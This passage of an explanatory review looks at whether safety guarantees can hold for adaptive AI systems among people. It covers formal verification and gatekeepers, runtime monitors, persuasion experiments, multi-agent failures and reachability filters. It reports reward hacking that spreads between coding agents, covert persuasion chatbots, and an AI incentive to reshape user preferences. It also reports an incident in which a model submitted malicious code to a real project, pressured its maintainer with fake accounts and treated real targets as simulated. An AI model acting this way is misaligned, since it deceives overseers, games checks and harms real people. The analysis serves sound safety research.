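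C and the variation budget are large for different kinds of drift. Suppose an action's cost rises permanently from −0.5 to 0.5 halfway through a million rounds. The variation in cost is only 1, but C is 500,000, because no fixed value fits both halves. So if a city redraws a junction once, the change is easy to handle under a variation budget, but a guarantee that depends on C becomes useless.

### Keeping constraints without forgetting skills

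An agent that discards old data loses what it learned about winter and has to relearn it the next year. Continual reinforcement learning is meant to preserve such skills. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep old skills while also meeting a safety constraint.

They built three simulated benchmarks. In two of them, a running robot (a two-legged "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant") must stay below a speed limit. The robot loses legs and gets them back, with a change every million steps. In the third, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

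The methods included PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs, and two algorithms designed to limit costs, CPO and CPPO-PID. Another, PPO+EWC, protects old skills by penalising changes to the network parameters θ that mattered in earlier tasks:

(λ/2) Σ_i F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ* are the parameters saved after an earlier task, F_i estimates how important each one was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC adds safety by subtracting five times the cost from the reward. In the table, forgetting is the reward lost on returning to a task, as a share of the improvement made while learning it:

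| Method | Cheetah, forgetting | Cheetah, cost | Arm, success | Arm, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Coursey and colleagues see a fundamental tension between safety and memory. Their CPO results support this, since CPO cut the cheetah's cost by 93% compared with PPO but forgot more than twice as much. However, CPPO-PID cut the cost almost as much and forgot no more than PPO, so the conflict may depend largely on the algorithm. Safety conflicted more clearly with task completion, since the two methods with the lowest costs almost stopped completing tasks when the mug was in the way. The arm's costs varied so widely across each method's five runs that the methods' exact ranking is uncertain.

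For a certificate, the timing of violations matters more than the averages. CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided the jump but rarely completed the task. The agents were told when each task changed, whereas a car on a road would have to detect the change itself. All these results are empirical, and the constraint limited average cost rather than prohibiting failure.

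### Comparing the speed of change with the speed of adaptation

A car may eventually adapt to a change and still crash before it does. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes checking in advance whether there is enough time. The agent summarises current conditions as a set of numbers, forecasts them a short time ahead, and computes

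r = A/(C_adapt + ε)

The ratio r is A / (C_adapt + ε), where A is the distance between present and forecast conditions, C_adapt is the size of change from which the agent can recover in time, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If r is above 1, the agent lowers the highest risk it will accept from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(r − 1), where λ sets how much the limit falls as r rises. With A = 3, C_adapt = 2, τ₀ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.15. A filter replaces any action whose risk exceeds the limit.

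In a simulated motorway merge, the method reduced violations from 6.9% to 4.4% of the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic. This is weak evidence about adaptation speed because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each window contained about 500 further changes. The test also did not include a filter with a fixed risk limit, so the benefit may come from filtering actions rather than from adapting the limit.

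*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), also by Tomashevskiy, does compare a similar method with fixed constraints. This method also adjusts its constraints to the forecast traffic and to how much of a safety budget is left. It averaged 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 for fixed constraints and 165.1 for no constraints. Reward was 110 with the adaptive method, 119 with fixed constraints and 178 with none. But the software read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car cannot do.

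Another problem is that the first of these methods estimates C_adapt only from changes after which the agent recovered. If the agent recovered from a change of size 5 once and failed 99 times, the one recovery would still count as evidence that it can handle a change of that size. Engineers would also need data on the failures to estimate how likely recovery is after a change of each size.

Tomashevskiy proves that if the environment responds smoothly to changes in conditions, a change of size δ raises the probability of a violation by at most Lδ, for some constant L. To use this bound as a certificate, engineers would have to know L and trust the forecast. Tomashevskiy measures the improvement in safety but does not prove it.

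### What a limit on the rate of change buys

Engineers can give a certificate an expiry date if they can justify a limit on the rate of change. The car in the earlier example travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs a gap of 14 m from a walker. Suppose wear reduces its braking by at most 0.01 m/s² a day, and a mechanic measures the brakes every 30 days. Braking then stays at or above 4.7 m/s² between inspections, and a gap of 14.9 m is enough. The extra 0.9 m covers the wear in every encounter, whereas a limit on regret or total violation covers only the sum over many encounters.

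Engineers can justify the figure of 0.01 by wearing out brakes in a laboratory, but they have no equivalent test for a city's pedestrians. At the invented crossing, the car exceeds its certified risk once more than 10% of people step out. Suppose 2% do so from habit, and another 0.1% because they have learned that the car stops. If the second group doubles every four weeks as people copy one another, the total passes 10% after about 25 weeks. Engineers who saw the group grow by 0.1 percentage points in the first four weeks, and took that as the fastest possible rate, would expect the certificate to last six years.

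The car's own adaptation can also use up the budget. The proofs for drifting environments assume the budget is a fixed property of the world, but each restart or software update gives people something new to learn. An algorithm that adapts faster may therefore face faster change. Dynamic regret, unlike policy regret, doesn't capture this, because it takes each episode's environment as given.

Frequent measurement helps because engineers then have to bound how much behavior can change only until the next count. If they count step-outs every week and withdraw the car at 8%, the share can reach only about 9.1% before the next count, provided the group that has learned doubles no faster than every four weeks. But if a popular video makes that group double in a week, the share can reach 14%.

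## Can a formal world model include people? The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

At a pedestrian crossing, engineers at least know which behaviour to count, but an AI agent that writes messages, sets prices or advises managers can affect people in ways that nobody has listed in advance. Some researchers still want such systems to meet safety standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for this. Its 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The plan depends on a mathematical model of the world, and critics doubt that such a model can include people.

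### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the notation used earlier, it could take the form

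P_μ(violation | a) ≤ ε for every μ in M

Here a is the AI's output, μ is the rule by which people respond to it, and M is the set of rules the world model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to be an over-approximation where feasible, so M should contain every rule people might actually follow, and possibly others.

The AI itself can remain a black box. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes a version with a "gatekeeper" in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the plan by co-author Nora Ammann. The AI has to supply a proof with every output, and the gatekeeper, a simple program, blocks any output whose proof fails. Because the gatekeeper never has to analyse the network, this answers one complaint in Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a small neural network with a few billion parameters is far too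 large for verification tools.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this level of assurance, partly because conditions change after the tests. For instance, human drivers might get used to automated cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

### How the plan treats people and uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model will often have to include people. They doubt anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check them all. This is the worst-case approach again, with M as the control bound. The same world model could describe the AI's sensors much more rigorously than it describes society.

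They also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

For an agent that acts once an hour, a year is 8,760 steps. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 42% chance of a safe year. A 99% chance requires an ε of about 1 in 870,000. Engineers might justify such a figure for an electrical transformer from decades of failure records, but they have no such records of how people respond to a new AI agent, and ε may rise as people learn about the agent.

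Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can do that, they say, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. A fraudster needs only one victim and one story that works, and can change the story as the victim responds, whereas a guarantee has to cover every reader of every message. An AI might also become very persuasive without anyone being able to extract from it a model of people with known error bounds. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

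### Too wide or too narrow

Suppose an AI agent wants to send someone an email, and M contains every possible human response. After reading the email, the recipient might transfer the company's money to a stranger or delete its records, so the verifier has to reject this email and every other one. This is the frozen robot problem with a far larger set of actions. The verifier even has to reject sending nothing, because people can do these things without receiving an email.

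One could instead limit how much the agent's action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But if the model allows that probability to be anything from 0 to 1 in both cases, sending the email might raise it from 0 to 1. To rule this out, the model would need to specify how the email changes the recipient's behaviour, which an unrestricted M leaves out.

If M is narrower, somebody has to show that real people never respond outside it. Engineers can bound a pedestrian's running speed, but nobody knows of a comparable bound on how people respond to words. One person may ignore a message that leads another to resign within a minute. Past responses can't establish a bound either, since an AI can write messages unlike any that people have received before.

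A neural network trained to predict people could make M narrower, but would not show that M is wide enough. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes this distinction between prediction and assurance. Learned world models can forecast likely events very well, but they usually don't include the operating assumptions or the limits on uncertainty. Zou also argues, much as Lucas did, that a good forecast doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions.

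Critics have raised several versions of this objection. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of checking whether a chatbot's answer could spread misinformation. The user might post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to anyone in the world, so the developers would not know whose minds to model. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and work out directly whether each is a problem.

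A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another reader suggested assuming that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than N bits of information. Under that assumption, people could safely use an AI up to N times if each answer reveals at most one bit. That reader conceded that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI might leak extra information in other ways, such as through the time it takes to answer.

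Limiting the number of bits an AI can output restricts how elaborately it can manipulate people, but not how much depends on its answer. Even a single bit can do great harm if people use it to decide whether to evacuate a hospital.

### Guarantees without an exact model

Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a correct model, which need not be exact. For example, a proof can rely on a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without giving the exact temperature. This is a good answer to part of Dickson's case, the claim that strong guarantees would require precise models of human bodies and minds. Dickson points out that mapping about a millionth of one brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, but a car's designers can calculate an upper limit on how far a pedestrian can run in two seconds without a map of the pedestrian's brain.

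The reply works fairly well for an agent that runs a power grid. Suppose the agent sets hourly prices for a million households, and each has a 1 kW car charger that it uses in any given hour with a probability of 10%. If the households decide independently, the chargers draw 100 MW on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 MW, so the engineers don't have to predict what any individual household will do.

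But if the agent cuts the price for an hour and 40% of households plug in, demand jumps to 400 MW. Averaging over many people cancels out their independent choices, but not a shared response to the agent. The model can still over-approximate demand, because the chargers can never draw more than 1,000 MW in total, whatever people learn. Keeping enough power stations ready for that would be expensive. The grid company could instead install a control that limits the chargers' total demand to 300 MW, and certify the agent for that figure. Some cars would charge later than their owners wanted, but the proof would no longer depend on how people respond to prices.

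Suppose an agent buys parts for a company by negotiating with suppliers over email. The company can't limit what a supplier does after reading a message. It can still prove useful things about the agent's own actions, such as that the agent never offers more than £50,000 or writes to anyone outside an approved list. These proofs hold for every possible reply. But the agent could still invent a rival bid, or push the price so low that the supplier skips safety checks.

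Ammann suggests a stricter rule against hidden messages in an AI's output. The verifier would have to prove that a solution is the only correct one, so the AI could only give that solution or decline to answer. A power grid scheduling problem might have a single best solution, but a negotiation has no single correct email, so the rule would block a negotiating agent altogether. Ammann also mentions a looser rule that limits how much information the AI can convey through its choice among several solutions, but this again requires deciding how many bits are safe.

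### Keeping to tasks where people matter little

Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable where the outcome depends on individuals in ways that don't average out, and does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. These concessions cover most of the critics' case about the email agent. Ammann considers the approach better suited to tasks such as managing electrical grids and supply chains.

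Omohundro narrows another disputed example in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds objected that predicting how a sequence would affect the human body is far beyond present biology. Omohundro replies that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list of safe ones, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would show that the machine follows the list, while the safety of the listed sequences would depend on the board's judgement. An email agent could similarly choose from a list of messages that people had approved, but it could then send little more than form letters.

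It is unclear what share of economically valuable work the restricted tasks represent. One reader asked Ammann about this. The post gives no figure, but Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range. Hatfield-Dodds complains that some advocates discuss closed, well-understood tasks when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary.

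Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restricted tools will stay restricted. Someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having a program carry out the answer. Omohundro treats this danger as a reason to build gatekeepers. But a gatekeeper at the grid company doesn't control an email agent that somebody else runs. The strongest case for restricted tasks may therefore be defensive, since verified infrastructure would be harder for other people's AI systems to attack.

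### Watching for failure and falling back

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking, while the AI runs, whether events still match the world model. If they don't, a trustworthy backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. Ammann describes a design like the safety filters discussed earlier, in which the verifier only has to look a few steps ahead and check that the backup could still restore safety.

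Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model, and it makes sense to check that condition. The difficulty is detecting a failure early enough for the backup to work.

For the grid, engineers can calculate how early the monitor must hand over to the backup. Suppose the backup needs five minutes to start extra power stations, and the chargers' control limits demand growth to 20 MW a minute. Demand could rise by 100 MW in that time, so the monitor must hand over while at least 100 MW of spare capacity remains. This figure holds however unexpectedly people behave.

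The email agent has no such safe state to return to, because it can't take back a message the supplier has read. The monitor has access only to the supplier's replies, so it may never detect that a message led the supplier to break a contract with someone else. The company could have an employee approve every email first, but the safety would then come from the employee's judgement.

A wide world model also makes monitoring less useful. If M allows every human response, no response can contradict it, and the monitor never raises an alarm. A narrower model can be contradicted, so it may help catch mistakes even if nobody can prove that it covers everyone. That would be worthwhile protection, but not the guarantee in the formula.

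Dalrymple and colleagues also propose authorising an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop. This would help against slow adaptation, such as suppliers gradually learning how the agent bargains, but not if the first email caused the harm.

### Why proofs about software can cover every input

Formal verification already works well for programs. Dickson describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to check that the software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

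AI has since made such proofs much less work. The AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. The new proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of almost 1.5 million per library.

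The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. A proof can cover them because, given a model of the processor and operating system, the code fully determines what the program does with each one, though the guarantee would not cover a faulty chip.

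People are hard to include because nobody has their code, not because they can respond in so many ways. A proof could show that the buying agent's email program won't crash on any message a supplier might send, but not what the supplier will do after receiving a message.

Dickson expected AI to provide major help with serious threats only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for software security. But Dickson also thought AI would help with proving before it helped with modelling and specification, and the new results fit this, because the fuzz tests had already defined what counted as a failure.

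### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is a £59 million programme, originally led by Dalrymple, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and by doing so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

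The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the programme had planned to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

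According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. ARIA cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications but will let the first-phase projects finish. The team on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

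These changes move the programme towards problems where the critics' objection is weakest. ARIA gives other reasons for the changes, so they don't show that it found people impossible to model. The programme ends in late 2027, and its present focus on cybersecurity will provide little evidence about whether a guarantee can cover people's responses to an AI.

Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy systems, robots that work around people, and models of epidemics and economies. According to the thesis, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The thesis also suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models with uncertain causes for consistency instead of correctness. A model of how people respond to an epidemic could pass that check and still leave out what they actually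 do.

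## General-purpose AI agents among people and other agents

Nobody can yet prove a limit on how people will respond to an AI agent's messages, but researchers have begun to measure those responses and how agents respond to one another. The effects range from a 1-percentage-point shift in users' opinions to a rise of more than 80 points in how often agents cheat. How misleading it is to test an agent alone therefore depends heavily on where people later use it.

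### What a conversation does to people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with AI moved them about 14 points towards the persuader's side, while a conversation with an elite debater moved them 8.3 points. Four of the debaters were world champions.

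Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Engineers could enforce such a limit without modelling the reader. But even with the limit, AI moved opinions by about 10 points, so engineers still could not treat users as a fixed part of the environment.

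In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among the people who answered again. After about four and a half months, the fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A certificate can't rely on such effects fading, since someone persuaded to send money to a fraudster would not get it back when the effect wore off.

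These participants had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. Their 3,160 participants used a chatbot for four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The true effect of the covert argument on this question could easily be zero, although a more sensitive three-question measure barely detected an effect.

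The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity does not fully explain the covert chatbot's smaller effect, because the estimated effect on users who received the arguments was only a fifth of the open conversation's. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

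A certificate that treated users' opinions as fixed would have been nearly right about this chatbot on average. But the average depends on how many people discuss a topic at length, which can change even if the software doesn't. Suppose each long conversation shifts opinion by 21 points. If 2% of users have one, the average shift is 0.4 points. If 20% do so in the weeks before a referendum, it is 4.2 points. Developers could count these conversations long before a survey detected the shift, much as engineers could count step-outs at the hypothetical crossing.

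Users with the covert version of the chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as other users. If the most suspicious users eventually left, data from those who stayed would make people look easier to influence than they are.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade code written specially to pass it, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault. Agents running the main model cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a record of one another's submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only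 honest work.

These agents were reactive rather than adaptive, because the model's parameters and the rule against cheating stayed the same. Their rule of behaviour μ(b|s) had not changed, but the state s now included an accepted cheat. Testing an agent alone measures μ(b|s) only in states where nobody else has cheated.

Suppose a company approves any agent that cheats in fewer than 10% of tests, and puts 16 copies of this one in a team. If each has an independent 7% chance of cheating at first, the chance that at least one cheats is 69%. If the automatic check accepts that cheat and everyone sees it, the expected rate of cheating in the next round is about 66%, even though every agent passed its own test. Vaid's teams started worse than this, with 33% cheating in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one extra sentence in their instructions, from which the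 agents could learn that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance.

Catching cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

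But the spread had limits. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company might avoid this problem by choosing its model carefully, but it can't choose the models behind other people's agents.

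### Why safe members do not make a safe team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a set limit, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how teams of the same model will do on another.

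A manager agent had divided the work into eight parts, and the agents writing those parts mostly kept to their own. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but less of the gap on the news task. Developers often want agents to keep to their assigned parts, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

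*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people, which is closer to the situation on a road. In one simulation, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The group achieved 64% of the best possible value when one Claude Opus 5 agent acted for everybody, but 30% when each researcher had a separate agent, even though the agents could message each other. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

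In another simulation, the agents arranged a joint order or booking in which one person had a particular request. The other agents almost always sent this request to the agent that confirmed the order, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47–67% of cases. When it didn't, the message had usually been sent in time, but the agent had confirmed the order before reading it.

Even complete data on individual choices may not be enough to determine how a group performs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Each agent received an arbitrary number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for every member. With the model Sol, agents sent 160 of 216 requests to option A when the numbers matched and 158 when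 they differed. Yet 9 of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs when the numbers differed, and none did when they matched. A likely reason is that copies of a model with the same evidence tend to make the same choice at the same time, which an average over individuals does not reveal.

### What helped

The table lists some of the changes that researchers tried in the experiments on cheating, shared resources and joint orders:

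| Problem | Change | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled cheat in the record | Two warnings from honest teammates | 76% cheated | 2.5% cheated |
| Accepted cheat in the record | Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% cheated | 68% cheated |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic (Opus 5) | Stricter booking instructions | 70.5% success | 95.3% success |
| Failed joint orders, run again (Opus 5) | Only a lead agent may confirm | 45.5% success | 47.4% success |
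| Failed joint orders, run again (Opus 5) | No confirmation while messages are unread | 45.5% success | 73.1% success |
| Nine agents dividing jobs (Sol) | A different number for each agent | 6.0 of 8 jobs | 7.25 of 8 jobs |

The most reliable change for the sepsis teams was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought all five models' teams back to about the level of a single agent, although one model still fell 8 points short on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Having a lead also improved results when agents shared a computing budget, but it made little difference for joint orders, where unread messages seem to have been the main problem.

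Many of these remedies need someone with authority over every agent. One company can appoint a safety lead for its own team, but a buying agent and a supplier's agent have no common manager. A rule built into a shared platform, such as the block on unread messages, works better for such agents. None of these remedies is a guarantee, because the rates come from particular simulations and models. Agents that keep memories between tasks would also face the learning-theory limits described earlier.

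### People missing from the test environment

A test environment can also include people its designers did not account for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, as was standard in AISI's tests at the time. According to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

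The simulated network did not include a software maintainer, so even a carefully checked proof that the model could do no harm within that network would not have ruled out harm to the maintainer.

### A safety filter for conversation

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose including people in the model from the start. They treat a conversation as a game of the kind used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends putting the food in a bowl, the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so a safe reply specifies a microwave-safe one. A filter that only checked each message for harmful content would probably miss this danger, because the harm comes a few steps later.

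The full state of the game combines the state of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state z. The AI has direct access only to z, which could be a language model's numerical encoding of the conversation so far, so the safety calculation uses z alone. The control bound H(z) contains everything the person might be expected to do next, given z. The failure set contains the values of z at which the AI judges that the person may have suffered serious harm, such as injury or financial ruin. The safety value then satisfies

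V(z) = max_a min_{h in H(z)} min{ℓ(z), E[V(z′)]}

Here a is the AI's output, h is the person's response, ℓ is the margin to failure, and E averages over what the AI might observe before it reaches its next internal state z′.

Like the safety filters described earlier, this one replaces any proposed output that would leave its cautious fallback policy unable to prevent failure. Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that if the conversation starts in a safe state and the person stays within H(z), the AI's internal state never enters the failure set, whatever the AI is trying to do.

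This protects the person only if z is accurate. If the AI doesn't notice that its advice has ruined someone, z stays outside the failure set and the theorem still holds. The AISI incident suggests that this is a practical concern. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in simulation, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. A filter that relied on the same belief might not have protected them.

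Averaging over observations is another weakness. If half of the possible observations lead to a value of 2 and half to −1, the average is 0.5 and the output passes, even though the AI can't guarantee safety after half of the observations. A strict guarantee would have to take the minimum over observations too.

Developers can already record z, since they run the model, but H(z) is much harder to establish. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking language models to simulate how people might respond. If 1,000 simulated people respond to a message and none does anything dangerous, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of simulated responses would be dangerous. This estimate doesn't cover real people, and the theorem requires a bound that real people never exceed. Developers can specify part of the failure set through explicit rules and users' reports of needs such as allergies,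 but they cannot yet measure every serious harm from inside a conversation.

Some later work focuses on quantities that are easier to measure. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to a language model's internal states to detect misaligned output early and steer the model away from it. Developers can record these states and label outputs, but an output that looks harmless may still lead a reader to do something dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies control theory to guardrails for generative AI so that agents can recover as well as refuse. Refusing is not always safe, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a patient's appointment may leave the patient without one.

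*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) comes closest to a certificate that a company could compute today. It treats the language model as the controller and the surrounding software as the system under control, which supplies the state. It uses logs to find a set of possible system behaviours that contains the true one with a chosen confidence, and this set takes the place of a bound on a person's actions. The failure set is irreversible harm, and the filter limits the probability of such harm within a task of bounded length, for any language model that acts through it.

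If logs show that a tool call caused no irreversible harm in 3,000 independent uses, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a task with 20 such calls carries a risk of at most 2%. But suppose the tool sends emails and the logs record every email as the same action. If a new language model writes far more persuasive emails than the old one, the old failure rate is poor evidence of how recipients will respond. The guarantee carries over to a new model only if the environment responds to the recorded action in the same way regardless of which model chose it. Lucas raised the same objection to using data from an old economic policy to predict the effects of a new one.

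### Changing what people want

All these filters need a fixed failure set, but an AI may be able to change what people regard as a failure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Besides the ordinary state s, the model includes the person's current preferences θ, which determine the reward function R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ, so an event may be good by the person's old preferences and bad by the new ones.

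Suppose an AI recommends either a book or videos each day for ten days. At first the person values a book at 5 and videos at 2, but after one day of videos they value a book at 1 and videos at 9. Ten days of books score 50. Ten days of videos score 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 by the person's preferences on each day, but only 20 by their original preferences. An AI that maximises the score by each day's preferences therefore has a reason to change the person's preferences. Scoring by the original preferences removes that reason here, but it would also penalise a teacher who helps someone learn to enjoy poetry. The 2024 paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

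This framework has no adversary, so the closest equivalent to a control bound is a limit on how θ can change in response to the AI. It doesn't supply a failure set either, because someone must first decide which version of the person's preferences counts. Researchers can measure small parts of θ today, as Velez and colleagues did by asking about basic income before and after the conversations, but they can't measure all of a person's preferences or predict how years of use will change them.

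The conversational filter is also vulnerable to influence, because it may learn about a person's needs from their feedback. An AI could keep its internal state outside the failure set by persuading the person that nothing is wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac partly address this by separating values, which the AI should promote, from critical needs, which it must never violate. This works fairly well for burns and bankruptcy, since an observer can check for them without asking the victim. It works less well for harms such as growing dependence on the chatbot, because the person may sincerely report being happy with it.
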